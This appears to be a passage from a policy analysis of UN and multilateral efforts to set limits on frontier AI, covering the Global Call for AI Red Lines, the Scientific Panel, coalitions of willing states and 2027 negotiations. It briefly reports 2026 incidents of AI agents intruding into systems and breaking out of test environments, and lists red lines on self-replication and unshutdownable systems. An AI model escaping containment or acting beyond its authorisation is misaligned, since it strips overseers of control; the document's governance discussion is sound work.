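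The veto blurs this distinction somewhat because, as a UN rule, it gives force to Washington's position. Without it, the Council could order the United States to accept inspectors, but nobody could enforce the order. Abolishing the veto would also require a change to the Charter, which the United States would have to ratify.

### Whether evidence moves states or only speeches

The summer's incidents changed what leaders talked about. Evidence that they also changed policy would be governments taking a different position on a text or an institution than they had before July. France, Finland and Norway are the best candidates. France went from hosting a summit largely about investment in 2025 to calling a Council meeting about loss of control. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders asked states to explore an international institution, which went further than anything their governments had sponsored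 at the UN before.

The governments that could block rules changed their positions much less. In September 2025 Council members disagreed over whether to centralise AI governance or leave it to national frameworks, as CADE noted, and a year later they were divided in much the same way. The American channel with China for AI incidents was a small step and restricts neither country's companies.

The record on autonomous weapons suggests that governments can move away from a treaty even as evidence of the danger grows. As drones became more autonomous on the battlefield, the United States changed its vote from yes to no. Proof that a weapon works persuades some governments to seek a treaty and others to keep the weapon. Frontier AI gives governments the same conflicting reasons, because an agent capable enough to break out of a test environment is also very valuable to the country that controls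 it.

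## What advocates concluded and how they changed course

By late 2026 many frontier risk advocates were pressing governments to ban, test or limit specific things, and putting less effort into winning agreement that AI might cause a catastrophe. They published few formal reviews of their record at the UN, so their lessons appear mainly in campaign documents, public statements and forum posts. Their demands did not always follow those lessons.

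### Asking for red lines instead of recognition

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, two days before the Security Council debated AI. The four-paragraph text asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The dangers it lists range from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and the manipulation of children.

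The organisers left the word "extinction" out of the text. They explained after the launch that they had hesitated over it, but that most heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign if it had been included. They preferred to write about losing meaningful human control, which they considered more concrete for policymakers and a step towards most of the worst outcomes.

The choice did bring in signatures. The campaign began with more than 200 prominent signatories and later passed 300, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Former presidents Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and several leading Chinese researchers. More than 90 organisations also joined, including the Chinese AI company Z.ai. But no government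 signed, and only governments could give the campaign what it asked for.

Advocates had called for red lines on AI before their disappointments at the UN. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao did so at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, before states had negotiated the Global Digital Compact, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The 2025 campaign added a deadline for red lines and a plan for establishing them through the UN and other forums.

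#### What the lines would forbid

The campaign gives ten examples of red lines but endorses none of them, because it wants scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions. Six concern how people use AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human, or carry out mass surveillance. The other four concern what AI systems can do:

- cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, if a developer releases them without control;
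- systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction;
- systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation;
- systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them.

A critic on an online forum objected that the central question was what the red lines were. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, pointed to the published examples, though he agreed that some red lines are fairly useless and others might do more harm than good.

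The examples show why definitions matter. A laboratory could let AI redesign its own successor without crossing the line on self-improvement, as long as a manager had authorised it. Much of the problem with OpenAI's agents in 2026 was that staff took days to notice the intrusion, which the shutdown rule would not have addressed.

To enforce the lines, the campaign wants a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an independent body to verify compliance. Its plan includes nearly everything the advocates had asked the UN for since 2023, except formal recognition of catastrophic risk.

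#### What had come of it by December 2026

The organisers set out several routes to an agreement, most of them with dates.

| Route in the campaign's plan | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| States endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 | The campaign held a workshop there but reports no endorsement |
| The Scientific Panel publishes a brief on verifiable red lines | The Panel published briefs on other subjects, including AI agents and capacity-building |
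| The Global Dialogue defines red lines in its outcome document in July 2026 | The co-chairs' areas of emerging agreement contain no prohibitions |
| States start work on an Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations | An Assembly committee approved a general draft on AI governance after a divided vote |
| A group of willing states launches treaty negotiations | Leaders signed declarations in New York and Paris, but neither opened negotiations |

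Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not agreed on a single red line for frontier AI, and no negotiation under way could produce one in time.

The organisers could point to smaller gains. In six months they held six workshops in five countries and spoke with diplomats from more than twenty. They report that the same six dangers came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is modest evidence of agreement, because the campaign's own examples already covered most of these dangers and people who attend a workshop on red lines probably like the idea. Support from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, mattered more because he asked for independent verification and common safety limits as well as red lines, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes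 AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

A year after the launch, the organisers narrowed their main demand. In the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect ask governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, until companies can do it safely. Governments would turn the limits that companies already set for themselves into one threshold that outsiders verify. The groups also want a regulator that can enforce safety rules, auditors who choose what to test, and public investigation of serious incidents.

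A single demand is easier to negotiate than ten, but governments may find this one harder to accept. Most governments lose nothing by banning AI-designed pathogens, whereas automated research could be worth a great deal to a leading laboratory and its home country. Negotiators would also have to decide when a researcher's use of AI to write code becomes self-improvement by the AI.

Asking for red lines makes sense if unsettled science was the main obstacle, since a government can ban self-replicating AI without having a view on the probability of extinction. It is much less promising if governments dislike limits of any kind. The campaign against autonomous weapons asked for a clear prohibition and still has no treaty. A good test would be a General Assembly vote on one precisely worded ban that would require most states to give up nothing. If no government proposed it, or most rejected it,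 the advocates' earlier talk of extinction was probably not why they had made little progress.

### Tying safety to access and benefits

At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, António Guterres and Barbados presented safety and access to AI as one programme. Guterres wanted governments to discuss a framework that included common tests, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could put the rules into practice, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also repeated his proposal for a global capacity-building fund.

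Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados gave small states their own reason to care about loss of control, one that doesn't depend on believing AI could cause human extinction. Asked whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, she said yes. She also wanted her government to buy a model only if it had a "kill switch" to cut the model off in an emergency.

The Scientific Panel's brief on capacity-building, published the day before the summit, makes a technical argument for the same combination. AI models perform worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so countries that test models in their own languages can find failures that a laboratory in California would miss. Money given for testing in exchange for votes would therefore also produce safety information.

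Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, led the work on safe AI at the first Global Dialogue. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they ask for a trust fund, modeled on the one that supports the climate panel, to bring poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups into the talks.

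The specialist safety groups had not gone as far in practice. The statement on self-improvement calls for independent scientists and civil society to be at the negotiating table, but none of its demands concerns computing power, training or money for developing countries. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls for capacity-building but left it out of his own four demands. These groups were offering G77 countries protection from a danger, which those countries might reasonably want but which does nothing to close the AI divide.

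Offering developing countries access to AI will get catastrophic risk into UN texts only if distrust or the priority of development kept it out. If something else did, these countries could receive more money and influence and still decline to mention loss of control. More immediately, the advocates have little to trade. The global fund still does not exist, and a promise of access without money will persuade few ministers. Wider access can also conflict with safety when it means more copies of powerful models that nobody can recall.

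### Working through the Scientific Panel

The red lines campaign wanted the Scientific Panel to explain which limits are clear and technically verifiable. The Panel's mandate forbids it to recommend prohibitions, but it could probably still do this. For example, it could report how reliably a test detects models that can copy themselves to another computer, and let governments decide whether to ban such models.

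That finding would then have to reach the diplomats. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay complain that the scientists and the negotiators work separately, and they want a formal channel between the Panel and the Dialogue before May 2027. They also propose building a common safety baseline from existing documents, such as the promises companies made in Seoul. The day after the Bridgetown summit, Guterres similarly told the Security Council that states should use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

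The Panel's two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, signed the red lines appeal before the Assembly appointed them. They understand what the campaign needs, but a government that opposes red lines could cite their signatures as a reason to dismiss a brief on the subject.

This strategy assumes that governments held back because they lacked an agreed finding. So far the evidence is discouraging, since the Security Council's September meeting appears to have produced no text even though the Panel's brief on AI agents came out two days earlier. But two days gave governments very little time to absorb it. The consultations before the second Dialogue will give them months to study the Panel's work. If their common understandings still leave out risks that the Panel has described clearly, a lack of evidence will not be a good explanation.

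### Building a coalition of willing states

From the start, the red lines campaign included a coalition of the willing among its routes to an agreement. In September 2026 its organisers asked more governments to join the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, and asked all the appeal's supporters to begin negotiating thresholds and a body able to verify them. By the organisers' count, the number of leaders backing the appeal had risen from 22 to more than 27 within three days.

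The Paris declaration on AI safety also gained signatories, although published counts differ. Stanciuc named six governments the day after the signing. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, as allAfrica reports.

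Some of the declaration's details are stronger than its critics imply. Developers promise to be able to shut models down during training and internal use, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. But the declaration sets no shared limit on risk, so a company can keep all its promises and still decide for itself how dangerous a model may be. This is why CeSIA, an organiser of the red lines campaign, was unimpressed.

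Macron suggested making such a coalition matter to outsiders by letting only companies that accept the declaration's principles into signatories' markets. Aguirre also wants countries to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. Such rules would put pressure on an American laboratory without the American government's consent, since the company would have to comply or lose customers. But market rules apply most easily to products on sale, so a laboratory could keep its most dangerous model for internal research and sell an older one abroad.

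The campaign cites the 1997 landmine treaty as proof that middle powers and civil society can produce binding rules without the largest military powers, but those powers dominate frontier AI.

Anyone who blames consensus drafting, American opposition or the small number of early supporters for the limited progress at the UN would naturally turn to a coalition of willing governments. But if the signatories will not write their promises into law, UN procedures and American opposition cannot explain it, because each government controls its own legislation. The strategy could also fail if companies leave smaller markets instead of accepting the conditions.

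### Seeking an American–Chinese understanding first

The evidence for this last lesson is mostly indirect. In a sentence that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, Anthropic has argued that a meaningful slowdown would require agreement among several well-funded laboratories in more than one country. Since the leading laboratories are in the United States and China, the argument points towards a deal between those two countries, though Anthropic does not say there that other countries should wait for one.

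In July 2026, employees of rival AI companies signed a joint statement calling on Washington to support an international effort on the necessary technology and governance, but not yet asking any company to slow down (Fortune, 2026). They presumably addressed a national government because it has authority over their employers. The red lines campaign also turns to national powers to show that agreement is possible, citing the 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans must control nuclear weapons.

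Putting this step first assumes that great-power consent was the main barrier. The two governments' understanding on AI incidents fits that view but does not confirm it, because it limits neither country's companies. The view would be weakened if Washington and Beijing agreed on real limits and other countries with advanced AI then refused to follow, perhaps because they had no part in the talks. It would also be weakened if a wider group agreed on rules first and used access to its markets to change what American and Chinese companies do.

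### Whether the UN deserves the effort

Few advocates have said outright that the movement should give up on the UN, but some of their demands make it almost irrelevant. Three days after the New York appeal and a day after the Council's meeting, Aguirre listed what every country must do at once:

- license AI systems both before development and before release;
- make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives;
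- halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement;
- shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of their markets.

A parliament could pass all of these without a UN resolution.

The best case for leaving starts with the UN's slowness. Bengio and others think the next few years may be decisive, and the General Assembly took eleven months to turn its promise of a scientific panel into a founding text. The people whose consent matters most also work elsewhere. Persuading ten senators in Washington may affect most of the world's frontier development, while an advocate who wins over ten delegations in New York may get only a sentence into a resolution. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute and other safety groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside American teachers, actors and Christian leaders, a coalition better suited to influencing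 Congress than the G77. Guterres, the UN's most sympathetic official, also leaves office at the end of December.

The best argument for staying in the UN processes is that AI rules will eventually need the cooperation of countries outside any smaller coalition. Dangerous capabilities become cheaper and spread, so a model that only a few companies can build today may later run in a country that has signed no agreement. That country will be more likely to cooperate if it helped write the rules. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. By that count, the summits and coalitions had left out more than half of the world's governments.

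The Center on International Cooperation acknowledges that the UN's inclusiveness, which makes it legitimate, also makes agreement on substance harder. Newsday reported that Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House expected the new UN bodies to be mostly powerless but still called them "a symbolic triumph".

The advocates also have a more defensive reason to stay. Governments will negotiate their common understandings on AI whether or not the advocates are in New York. The Assembly may also decide in 2027 whether to continue the Scientific Panel, the one institution the advocates have won, and they could lose it if they leave.

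The dispute is mostly about how to divide effort between national and international work, since the Future of Life Institute signed the appeal for international negotiations on the same day that Aguirre published his national demands. The case for concentrating on national capitals is stronger if the goal is binding limits in the next year or two. But leaving the UN processes altogether would free up very little, because protecting the Panel and proposing a sentence on loss of control would take only a few experienced people and a friendly government. A separate group of more than 60 organisations and experts has called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). That would need both an agreement among states and national enforcement.

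### The occasions in 2027 that will test these lessons

| Date | Occasion | What it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 May | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Common understandings on priorities for AI governance |
| June | AI summit, Geneva | A declaration or new promises by companies |
| September | Review of the Global Digital Compact | A decision on the future of the Panel and the Dialogue |
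| Throughout the year | Britain's G20 presidency | Common standards for frontier AI |
| Late November | End of the year Guterres gave states in Bridgetown | A multilateral framework for managing AI risks |

The New York meeting will test whether the Panel's findings and the new attention to developing countries can change a UN text. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea will chair the meeting and must also hold the consultations on common understandings. They inherit a dispute over the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance that the first co-chairs recorded but could not settle. A reference to loss of control in the text would be a clear gain. If the text again offers only a general phrase about human oversight, even after the incidents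 of 2026 and with small states in a leading role, that would suggest that better evidence and wider participation are not enough.

The willing governments will have a chance in Geneva to turn the Paris promises into shared limits. The summit's theme of innovation and trust allows discussion of safety but does not guarantee it much attention. An agreed threshold for dangerous capabilities would answer CeSIA's criticism. If the governments that signed in Paris only repeat their promises, the coalition will have grown without adopting stricter commitments.

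Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The group includes the United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil and South Africa, but not Barbados or Pakistan. It is small enough for serious bargaining, but because it adopts declarations by consensus, Washington or Beijing could block the result. If both accepted common testing standards, they would show that they can agree on more than a channel for reporting incidents. If either refused, Britain would have to choose between a weaker text for the whole G20 and a stronger one for the governments willing to sign it.
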